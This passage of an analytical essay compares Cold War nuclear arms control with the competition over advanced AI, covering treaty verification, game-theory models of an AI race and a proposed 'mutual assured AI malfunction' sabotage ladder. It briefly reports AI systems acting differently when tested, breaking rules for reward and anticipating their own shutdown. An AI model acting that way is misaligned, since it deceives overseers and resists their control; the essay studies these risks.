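Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, lists some interests that the United States and the Soviet Union shared. Neither would gain from a war that began through a false alarm, a panic or a loss of control, or from being dragged into one by a third country. Both might also save money by dropping programs that canceled each other out. They could act on these interests without trusting each other. Schelling thought the two sides would understand each other better if they openly admitted their distrust, and he pointed out that ancient despots who hated one another had kept the peace by exchanging hostages.

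Analysts had to work out whether a particular arms limit would help. A missile submarine might be good because it could survive an attack and retaliate, or bad because it could approach the enemy's coast and strike without warning. Schelling expected the answers to go out of date. A satellite that both sides welcomed for its warnings might prove useful for finding targets a year later. And once a proposal was specific enough to judge, it might favor one side so clearly that the other would never accept it.

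He hoped that informal restraint might avoid some of these problems. The nuclear powers had stopped testing in 1958 without signing anything, and each presumably held back because the others did. This lasted less than three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

A deeper objection, which Jervis describes, is that the theory treats the two countries as interchangeable. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend Western Europe. Colin Gray argued that it could not accept so much stability that nobody would believe the promise. Jervis replies that any fighting in Europe might get out of control, and that fear of this would deter Moscow even if its own missiles were safe from attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, a Soviet officer on the island shot down an American U-2 against Moscow's wishes. This is a good answer,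 but it makes deterrence depend on the same loss of control that arms control was supposed to make less likely.

### From measures to limits

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. To limit weapons, negotiators needed a unit that both sides could count, and they chose launchers largely because satellites could see them. Missile silos took many months to dig, and missile submarines came out of a few known shipyards, so each country could count the other's launchers from space. This mattered because Moscow had long refused to admit inspectors. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" (satellites and other remote sensors) and not to hide launchers from them.

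The first SALT agreements, signed in May 1972, included a five-year freeze on missile launchers. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020), the Soviet Union could have up to 1,618 ICBMs and, if it dismantled older launchers, up to 950 submarine missiles. The United States stayed at about 1,054 ICBMs and could have up to 710 submarine launchers.

Satellites could not count the warheads inside a closed silo or measure a missile's accuracy. Even so, the number of launchers became the public measure of the nuclear balance, and in 1976 the CIA warned that nobody could judge a force's adequacy by counting launchers. Later negotiators tried to count something closer to what mattered, and each step required better verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement).

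| Agreement | Main things limited | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | Launchers and bombers, with lower limits for missiles with several separately aimed warheads | The same, plus a rule that if one missile of a type had flown with several warheads, all of that type counted |
| START I, 1991 | Warheads, using an agreed number for each type of missile, and throw-weight | Inspections, exchanges of data and recordings from missile tests |
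| New START, 2010 | Warheads actually on deployed missiles, plus one for each bomber | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data and notices of movements |

The SALT II counting rule relied on flight tests, which sensors could observe, instead of on inspecting the missiles themselves. It deliberately overcounted because the alternative was to trust the other side. But none of the four agreements limited missile accuracy, which had more effect than any other factor on how many silos would survive a first strike.

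Assessment also shaped American planning outside the negotiations. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*, a 1976 review of defense policy, lists President Nixon's 1969 criteria for nuclear forces, one of which was to avoid encouraging the Soviet Union to plan on striking first. Guidance from 1974 went further and called for forces that Moscow could not reasonably see as a threat to disarm it, and for the ability to offset any Soviet improvement that might alter the balance. These aims conflicted, since the Soviet officers whom John Hines later interviewed had taken accurate American missiles as a sign of a threat to disarm their country.

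### The ABM Treaty

The other main agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, is the clearest case of analysis becoming law. It banned nationwide missile defenses and limited each country to two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site.

The argument for the ban started from a danger in the earlier two-country example, where even a small defense could let A stop the 12 warheads B had left after a first strike. B would expect this and could buy 12 more survivable warheads, probably for less than A had spent on its interceptors. A would then need a bigger defense. Both countries would have more weapons but be no safer, and in a crisis each would worry more about striking second.

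The need for verification shaped the treaty's details. A country can produce interceptors unseen in a factory, but the large radars needed to guide them take years to build and are easy to see from space. The treaty therefore restricted where each side could put big radars, even ones meant only for warning. In 1983, a few years into its construction, American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border where the treaty allowed warning radars. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, and only in 1989 admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to tear it down.

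It is less clear that the American argument persuaded Moscow. Robert McNamara presented it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, but Kosygin was unmoved and defended antimissile systems as a way to save lives. Some scholars think that American experts gradually persuaded their Soviet colleagues. But Cameron describes Soviet negotiators seeking limits on technologically advanced American defenses while demanding concessions on offensive forces that Washington would not make. This suggests that the Soviets wanted limits for a simpler reason, which was that the Americans were ahead in missile defense. Hines's Soviet witnesses also said that their side never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal. The two governments could sign the treaty without agreeing on a theory of stability, as long as each preferred it to a competition in building defenses.

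### Agreements about accidents and misreading

Four agreements dealt more directly with accidents and false alarms.

In 1961 Schelling led a government study of how war could start by accident or miscalculation, which recommended a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis then showed the need for one, when a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to arrive and be translated. The hotline agreement of June 1963 required each side to maintain a teleprinter circuit and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but it did not require either side to use the link.

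The best evidence that the hotline worked comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson used it to tell Kosygin that the American aircraft heading for the scene were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders in the area might have suspected a worse reason for the flights. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

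In the 1971 accidents agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain and improve, as it saw fit, its own safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each also had to notify the other immediately of an unexplained nuclear incident, or of unidentified objects on its warning systems, if these could create a risk of war. Each had to give advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its territory toward the other.

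There is little evidence that the accident provisions worked. No inspector could check the safeguards, and there is no public case of either side reporting a nuclear accident under the agreement. When a training tape set off the American false alarm of November 1979, Moscow apparently learned of it from the press. Leonid Brezhnev then wrote to President Carter that there should be no errors in such matters. American officials could argue that the false alarm did not require notice because they had identified it quickly. This was a weakness in the agreement, because the country that made a mistake also decided whether the mistake was dangerous.

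American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other, cutting across each other's paths and sometimes colliding. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use standard signals, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at passing ships. Officers from the two navies also met every year to go through complaints.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones found that serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year under the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the drop. But the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped, and the two fleets crowded into the Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war without a serious clash. The agreement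 did not cover submerged submarines, and it could not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed.

**The 1987 risk reduction centers** were permanently staffed offices, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defense ministry, that exchanged routine notices. From 1988 these included at least 24 hours' warning of every long-range missile test. The centers were not meant for crises, and it is hard to name a war they prevented. But they clearly worked as a channel for routine notices, exchanging more than 25,000 under New START alone.

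Advance notice of a rocket launch helps only if it reaches the radar operators. Norway told Moscow beforehand about the research rocket that alarmed Russian operators in 1995, but the message did not reach them.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement looks best partly because ships met so often. The navies could see within a year or two whether the rules were helping, and officers on both sides had a personal interest in avoiding collisions. Nuclear accidents that might start a war were so rare that the record would look much the same whether the 1971 agreement worked very well or not at all.

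### Telling a rival about locks

In the early 1960s American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have better control of its weapons, because a Soviet missile launched without authorization would hit the United States. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on arms restraint. He publicly described American precautions, including permissive action links, the coded locks Kennedy had ordered that June for weapons in Europe. He hoped Moscow would take similar steps.

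He explained the idea but did not hand over the hardware. It is hard to tell how much difference this made. Soviet officers told Hines that the General Staff set out to prevent unauthorized use in the early 1970s, nearly a decade after his explanation, and the Soviets may have reached the idea on their own.

The United States withheld its nuclear weapon locks in other cases. Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in them in the 1990s but did not get the technology. After September 2001 Washington gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its weapons, but not the locks. American officials worried about revealing warhead designs and about breaking the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some Pakistanis feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

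Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares cases like these in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that the technology matters as well as the politics. A government can explain a simple safeguard in a speech without revealing much. A more complex one is closely tied to the weapon's design, so engineers can share it only by working closely together, which may reveal secrets. That requires trust between the experts on both sides, which usually takes years to build. American and Russian weapons scientists built it in the 1990s, when they visited each other's laboratories and worked together on securing nuclear material.

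The contrast between the Soviet Union and China supports Ding. Washington was more open with Moscow in 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis, than with Beijing in the 1990s, when relations were much better, so hostility alone can't explain the difference. By then, American locks had become more sophisticated and more deeply built into the warheads. Still, Ding has only a handful of cases, and many other things changed in those 30 years.

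Governments may also take more risks with safer weapons. Sandia's engineers suggested in 1961 that safer weapons might let commanders keep forces at higher alert, and a rival given locks might do the same. That would be a reason to share locks cautiously, but probably not to refuse, because governments have put weapons on alert even without good locks.

### Did SALT I only move the competition?

Critics of arms control complained mainly that limits pushed the competition into whatever the negotiators had not counted, that governments signed treaties to gain an advantage, and that nobody could check the important things. The 1972 freeze on launchers is a fair test of all three complaints.

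The complaint about uncounted weapons is mostly right. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles, which would have carried 1,710 warheads at one per missile. By the late 1970s, it had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman IIIs and about ten on each of 496 Poseidons, raising the total to roughly 7,300 without changing the number of launchers. The Soviet Union also put multiple warheads on its missiles, which led to American fears about vulnerable silos. The agreement had therefore left out the development that would most worry each side.

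But the United States began deploying both missiles in 1970, before the freeze, so the freeze did not cause the change, though it did add some pressure. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird insisted on new weapons as a condition of the Pentagon's support, and the administration went ahead with the MX missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Schelling, who had liked the 1972 agreements, complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks". Negotiators were arguing about numbers of weapons without limiting their accuracy or speed of delivery.

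Both sides sought an advantage. In August 1969 the Senate approved funds for Nixon's missile defense by a single vote, and Nixon doubted that Congress would pay for enough new weapons to match the Soviet buildup. He got a cap on Soviet launchers partly by trading away a defense he might not have been able to build. Maurer argues in a book on SALT that American leaders meant to steer the competition toward technology, where the United States was stronger. *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy* adds another selfish motive for an agreement, which is to divide adversaries from one another.

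Senator Henry Jackson thought Nixon had given away too much, and Nixon privately shared some of these doubts. Their doubts do not show that the bargain was bad. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies three purposes of arms control talks, disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds all three in the ABM Treaty. Governments with different priorities can both gain from an agreement. Moscow stopped an American missile defense that worried it, while Washington halted a launcher race it was losing.

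Cameron thinks new American weapons even helped preserve the wider system by reassuring allies such as West Germany, which might otherwise have wanted nuclear weapons of their own. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would justify almost any weapon an ally liked, including ones that frightened Moscow into planning to launch on warning.

Satellites could verify the 1972 freeze because they could count silos well enough that neither side could have hidden a few hundred. They could not have verified a limit on warheads, which would have required inspectors to open missiles, and the Soviet government of 1972 would not have allowed that. Better assessments could help negotiators decide what was worth limiting, but they could not make Moscow accept inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev did accept them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Jervis credits the progress of those years mainly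 to change inside the Soviet Union and much less to technical ingenuity.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, but most of its verification had ended well before then. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, counted under the treaty's own rules, and inspectors made 328 visits to check compliance. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would stay within the limits.

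President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did too. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's source said that the two sides were not talking and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that by late September a Kremlin spokesman was saying talks should have begun "yesterday".

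Neither country needed to build new missiles to exceed the old limits. American ICBMs carry one warhead each, but some can carry three, and satellite photographs would not show whether the extra warheads had been added. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative to the United Nations in Geneva, said that Washington had confirmed it was ready to use this spare capacity and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, relays this for Russian state television, so it is Moscow's account of American plans. Without inspections, each side will now have to estimate whether the other has made such changes, much as analysts did in the 1970s.

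The expiry did not end the 1971 accidents agreement, which has no end date, or the 1988 promise to give notice of missile tests.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed in 1985. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, found no commitment to reduce arsenals and no date for the talks.

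China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition, which was a small sign of movement. Trump said a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but called deep American cuts "a hard thing" to do.

China and the United States last held official talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and American arms transfers to Taiwan led Beijing not to follow them up. In 2026 their officials met quietly about American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Cooperation on safety has also shrunk. The two countries opened a center for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed their official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. In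 July 2026 the center hosted a meeting of experts from both countries instead.

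## How far does advanced AI resemble the nuclear case?

Advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons in its stakes and in the rivalry around it, but it lacks most of the features that made Cold War calculations possible. Nuclear analysts could count launchers, rely on well-tested physics, and focus on a few governments that controlled their own weapons. In late 2026, the closest equivalent to counting launchers is counting AI chips, no theory reliably predicts what a new system will do, and private companies own most of the leading systems. The biggest difference may be that an AI developer could cause a catastrophe without deciding to attack anyone.

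### Counting and predicting

Nuclear forces were "hardware-bound, visible, and countable", as the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). AI is partly countable, because training a leading system takes a very large number of specialized chips, in data centers that satellites can see. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. The three authors want governments to track chips much as they track enriched uranium.

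A chip count, like a launcher count, leaves out quality. Satellites can't show how good a company's algorithms are or what it is running in a data center. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. The leading systems can often recognize when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they are. A rival can buy access to a released model and try it out, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile, but this reveals little about the models a company hasn't released.

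The physics of nuclear explosions was also fairly well understood, so analysts who disagreed about the accuracy of Soviet missiles could still agree on most of what a warhead would do. AI researchers have "scaling laws", which relate computing power to performance and which, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. Developers can use these laws to forecast average performance, but not to predict whether a new system will follow instructions. They train systems partly by rewarding good results. This shapes what a system does, but why it does it remains largely unknown, and many different goals could produce the same behavior in training.

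Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody can make a similar calculation for losing control of AI. Testing is a poor substitute in the most worrying case, where AI systems design their own successors, because a failed test might itself cause the loss of control.

Cold War analysts also had more time, and the Net Evaluation Subcommittee could reasonably study wars five years ahead. Experts on AI can differ by decades about how soon advanced systems will arrive, even within one collection. In 2025 Kreps assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was 15 to 30 years away. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than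 people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast.

AI systems now do much of the engineering behind new AI systems, which could speed up AI development further. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. At that pace, it would be hard to keep looking 20 to 25 years ahead, as Andrew Marshall did.

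Armies may change more slowly than laboratories do. Jeffrey Ding points out that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies. The nuclear age also began quickly. The first atomic bomb came seven years after the discovery of fission, and the first hydrogen bomb came seven years after that. The pace of AI in 2026 is closer to that of nuclear development in the 1940s and 1950s than in the 1970s, when analysts did their most elaborate calculations.

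### Owners and decisions

For most of the Cold War, American analysts could concentrate on one rival, whereas a 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can afford to train the leading systems, but keeping those systems in so few hands is difficult. A thief who copies a model's file can run it on other chips. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that most estimates put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-equipped government spies. Rivals can also train their own models on a better model's answers, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download.

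Truman could refuse to hand atomic weapons to the armed services because his government owned the weapons. Private companies own the leading American AI systems, and the Pentagon's recent agreements with those companies make it a customer. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the defense analyst Iskander Rehman warns that important military technology could develop outside the government's control, or even without its knowledge. Cold War negotiators, by contrast, knew in detail what their own side had. Private control of AI may not last, since the American government took over telegraph lines and merchant ships in past wars and could do something similar with AI.

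Nearly all the deaths in Cold War studies would have followed someone's decision to fire, although nuclear weapons could also go off by accident. Rehman writes that nuclear security ultimately meant controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, while AI developers must also control a system that might outwit them. People still decide to build and release such a system, but they would not think of this as an attack and would probably expect to benefit from it.

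Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways to lose control of AI. Companies and armies might hand over decisions little by little until they could no longer take them back. One person might deliberately release a dangerous system, or automated AI research might advance faster than its safeguards.

There is already evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns a reward. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such behavior is worrying, but it is much less serious than an AI system that nobody can bring back under control.

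### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expresses the difference between attacking a rival and endangering everyone as a pair of formulas.

The first describes a nuclear standoff. A government is considering a first strike that costs I to carry out. With probability p the strike succeeds and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. If the government waits, there is no war, so it gains and loses nothing. Striking is worthwhile only if pV − (1 − p)D − I is above zero, which means the prize must be larger than:

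V = (I + (1 − p)D) ÷ p

If p is 0.1 and I is 1, the prize has to exceed 910 to justify a strike when D is 100, and 1,810 when D is 200. The threat of greater damage makes a strike harder to justify, which is how deterrence is supposed to work.

In the AI race, two countries are close to deploying a system that would give the winner everything. I is now the cost of deploying it, and p is the chance that it turns out to be safe. If it isn't safe, both countries suffer D, no matter which one deployed it. Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other goes ahead with the same chance of safety. Each country therefore compares two amounts:

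- Deploying is worth pV − (1 − p)D − I.
- Waiting is worth −(1 − p)D.

The expected damage is the same in both, so it cancels out. Deploying is better whenever pV is greater than I, or equivalently when V is greater than I ÷ p. With the same numbers as before, this threshold is 10, whether D is 100, 200 or the damage from human extinction.

Suppose the prize is worth 500 and D is 100. A country can expect to lose 41 if it deploys and 90 if it waits, so each has a reason to deploy, even though both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes between 10 and 910 the "suicide region" because a country in that range deploys even though it expects to lose by it. When D is 200, the region extends to 1,810.

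Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself. It might convince everyone that D is larger than they had thought, but D has no effect on the decision. The disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making reckless developers pay or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize.

### Does waiting really change nothing?

This result depends on the assumption that one country's waiting leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. A slightly more general formula makes the assumption easier to test:

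V = (I + D × added risk) ÷ p

The added risk is the chance of catastrophe if a country acts minus the chance if it waits. It is 90 percentage points in the nuclear standoff and zero in Tan's AI race. The table also includes some illustrative cases. I is 1 in every row, and p is 0.1 in all but the last.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe if the country acts | Chance if it waits | Prize needed, D = 100 | Prize needed, D = 200 |
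|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear standoff | 90% | 0% | 910 | 1,810 |
| AI race, rival certain to deploy | 90% | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| AI race, rival 90% likely to deploy | 90% | 81% | 100 | 190 |
| AI race, rival 50% likely to deploy | 90% | 45% | 460 | 910 |
| AI race, rival certain to deploy but uses the extra time to make its system safer | 90% | 50% | 410 | 810 |
| AI race, country thinks its own system is safer than the rival's (p = 0.2) | 80% | 90% | Below zero | Below zero |

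If there is even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back, the threshold is ten times higher and the size of the disaster matters again. The size also matters if the rival is certain to deploy but does so later and more safely. This is plausible under Tan's assumptions, since more research time makes a system safer in the model.

The last row shows an effect in the opposite direction, which Tan calls the "savior's trap". A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's would deploy even if winning the race gained it nothing, to keep the rival from going first. The more it feared a catastrophe, the more it would hurry. Both countries can believe their own safety work is better, though at most one can be right.

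Tan's nuclear standoff is also unusually calm, because a government that waits is sure of peace. In the crises that Schelling and Kent studied, waiting was dangerous too. The AI race in the model resembles one of those crises more than an ordinary year of the Cold War. The two formulas therefore differ partly because the rival is certain to hold back in the nuclear standoff and certain not to in the AI race.

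Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it unrealistic to treat any government as certain to race. In their view, a country that starts racing helps convince its rival to race too, while restraint makes the rival less likely to race. They rank the outcomes by giving each country 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. On this ranking, racing is the better response to a rival that races, but it gains nothing against one that holds back. The numbers are rough judgments, so they can't prove that restraint is best. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

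Two other models, both published by RAND, allow for some cooperation. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2025) find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from AI with the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that the United States and China would sabotage each other in a single round of competition, and that the possibility of preemptive strikes makes matters worse. But when Root adds shared risks that build up over time, cooperation could become possible.

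Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues modeled the choice before a race begins, when both sides can still decide to cooperate. The distinction is fair, but a great deal then depends on whether a race has already passed the point where either side can stop, and Tan assumes in the model that it has.

The assumption that the loser gets nothing is also doubtful. If the loser kept 45 percent of the prize, Tan's threshold would rise from 10 to 100, though it would still not depend on D. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a lead of one model generation would let a country dominate the rest, since rivals could steal the model or catch up. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let anyone safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could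 respond with decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, a nuclear power that lost an AI race would still have its deterrent.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Tan's two countries can only deploy or wait. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments can also wreck a rival's project before it is finished.

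They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. If a rival is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, a government is in danger whether the rival keeps control of it or not. It therefore has a strong reason to sabotage the project. A rival that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance in the first place. The possible attacks form a ladder:

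1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on those data centers or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is very hard. Burying a large data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and could raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. They suggest that governments agree not to attempt such protection, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses.

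Most of the difficulties with sabotaging an AI project come from its timing. Nuclear retaliation would follow an attack that everyone could see, whereas sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, when its owner can still say that it is harmless.

One difference is detection. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test on paper filters, but some senior American officials still did not believe the result. The Modern War Institute essay expresses doubt that there will be any such evidence of the first superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if a rival began to hide its work, a government might attack the wrong data center. They also expect better algorithms and training spread over many sites to reduce the need for huge data centers.

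*Superintelligence Strategy* addresses some of this. It argues that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers. The threat of sabotage would also give governments leverage to demand inspections, which AI systems might one day carry out without revealing secrets. This is a fairly good answer while the leading projects need enormous buildings, although finding a building is easier than learning how dangerous the model inside is. The authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

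The trigger for an attack is also unclear. Nuclear deterrence had a fairly clear threshold, the use of a nuclear weapon. Under MAIM, a government would have to decide how much progress was too much while ordinary AI kept improving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM can deter only if both sides already believe that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive. Leaders who dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would not expect sabotage, so the threat would not restrain them.

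Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments should explain in advance how their responses would escalate, and should distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that run consumer services. They do not say exactly where the line should be, and they list defining thresholds among AI's "wicked problems", open-ended problems that no technical fix will settle. Fully automated AI research is probably the best candidate for a threshold, since they think running it at full speed would lead to loss of control by default. An outsider might still struggle to tell it from research in which people use a lot of AI help.

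The most serious objection is escalation. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over seemingly harmless activity by the other. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, so nobody can rule it out. Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would probably make physical attacks unnecessary. They want governments to improve their cyberattack capabilities and to put large data centers far from cities in case someone uses missiles.

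Cyberattacks may not remain effective, however, because developers could use their own AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software. If this worked well enough, missiles would be the only credible threat left. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which helps to hide covert sabotage. But hiding it also weakens it as a deterrent, because a developer that doesn't know it has been attacked has no reason to be more cautious.

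Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether, because a race could also end in nuclear war and they can't tell which path is riskier. Even a temporary delay would give researchers more time to work on safety. This is a reasonable case for considering sabotage as a last resort. The claim that MAIM is already stable is harder to accept, because nuclear deterrence had a clearer threshold and still needed protected missiles, submarines and a treaty on defenses.

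### Arguments over the analogy

Most of the scholars whose work Hatz reviewed agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy, while a nuclear warhead has one purpose. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

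This is a strong objection to treating all AI as a weapon, but a weaker one to comparing AI with nuclear weapons on a particular danger, because an AI system that escaped control could do great harm even if its makers had built it for office work.

Hatz argues that the differences can be instructive too. Many scholars have considered the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for an AI agency, and learned much from the reasons it would not fit, such as the difficulty of monitoring software. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He concluded that developers should not leave safety work until just before they build very powerful AI, because their rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it.

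The analogy can also apply between people and machines. Rendall and colleagues describe a case where people fear that an AI system is about to gain the upper hand, while the system predicts that they will shut it down. Each side might have a reason to act first even if both preferred to cooperate, as in Schelling's story of the homeowner and the burglar.

People who take the nuclear comparison seriously can draw opposite lessons from it. Kreps attributes the crises of the early Cold War to deep uncertainty about the other side, and concludes that a fast and fairly open race to AGI might be safer than a long, murky one. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies to cut corners. He notes that companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, while outside testing now tends to take days or weeks. The missile gap supports Kreps's view that uncertainty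 is dangerous, but satellite photographs ended that uncertainty, which building missiles faster would not have done.

Others doubt that advanced AI poses a comparable danger. Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if people cannot currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to adopt good values on its own. In a 2023 survey, only 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to believe that AI systems will simply obey, but the argument that rule-breaking could lead to a permanent loss of control is still theoretical.

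One can also take the danger seriously but doubt that there is a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, concludes that the story of China racing toward superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were in a race. They add that the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia's powerful H200 chips go to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it were determined to win above all else.

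But in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the doubters are right, neither country is yet certain to deploy no matter what the other does, and the "suicide region" is still avoidable. Each government could make it harder to avoid by acting as if the race had already begun.

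## Which ways of assessing a competition carry over to AI?

Most Cold War ways of assessing a competition carry over to AI in some form, but the ones that produced precise numbers carry over least well. Analysts can compare rivals and study how each sees the other, much as Andrew Marshall's office did. They can't yet calculate the damage from a loss of control over AI or show that the probability of such a loss is below a chosen limit.

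| Practice | Does it carry over? | How loss of control enters |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing both sides together | With changes | Only if analysts add a measure of shared risk |
| Asking how the rival sees the balance | Yes | Through what the rival believes about the danger |
| Tracking long trends | With changes, over months more than decades | Through signs that AI is automating AI research |
| Estimating losses to both sides | As scenarios, not forecasts | Directly, but without reliable numbers |
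| Setting acceptable probabilities | As a goal that nobody can yet show a system meets | Directly |
| Learning from near misses | With changes | Through records of how far each failure got |

### Comparing both sides

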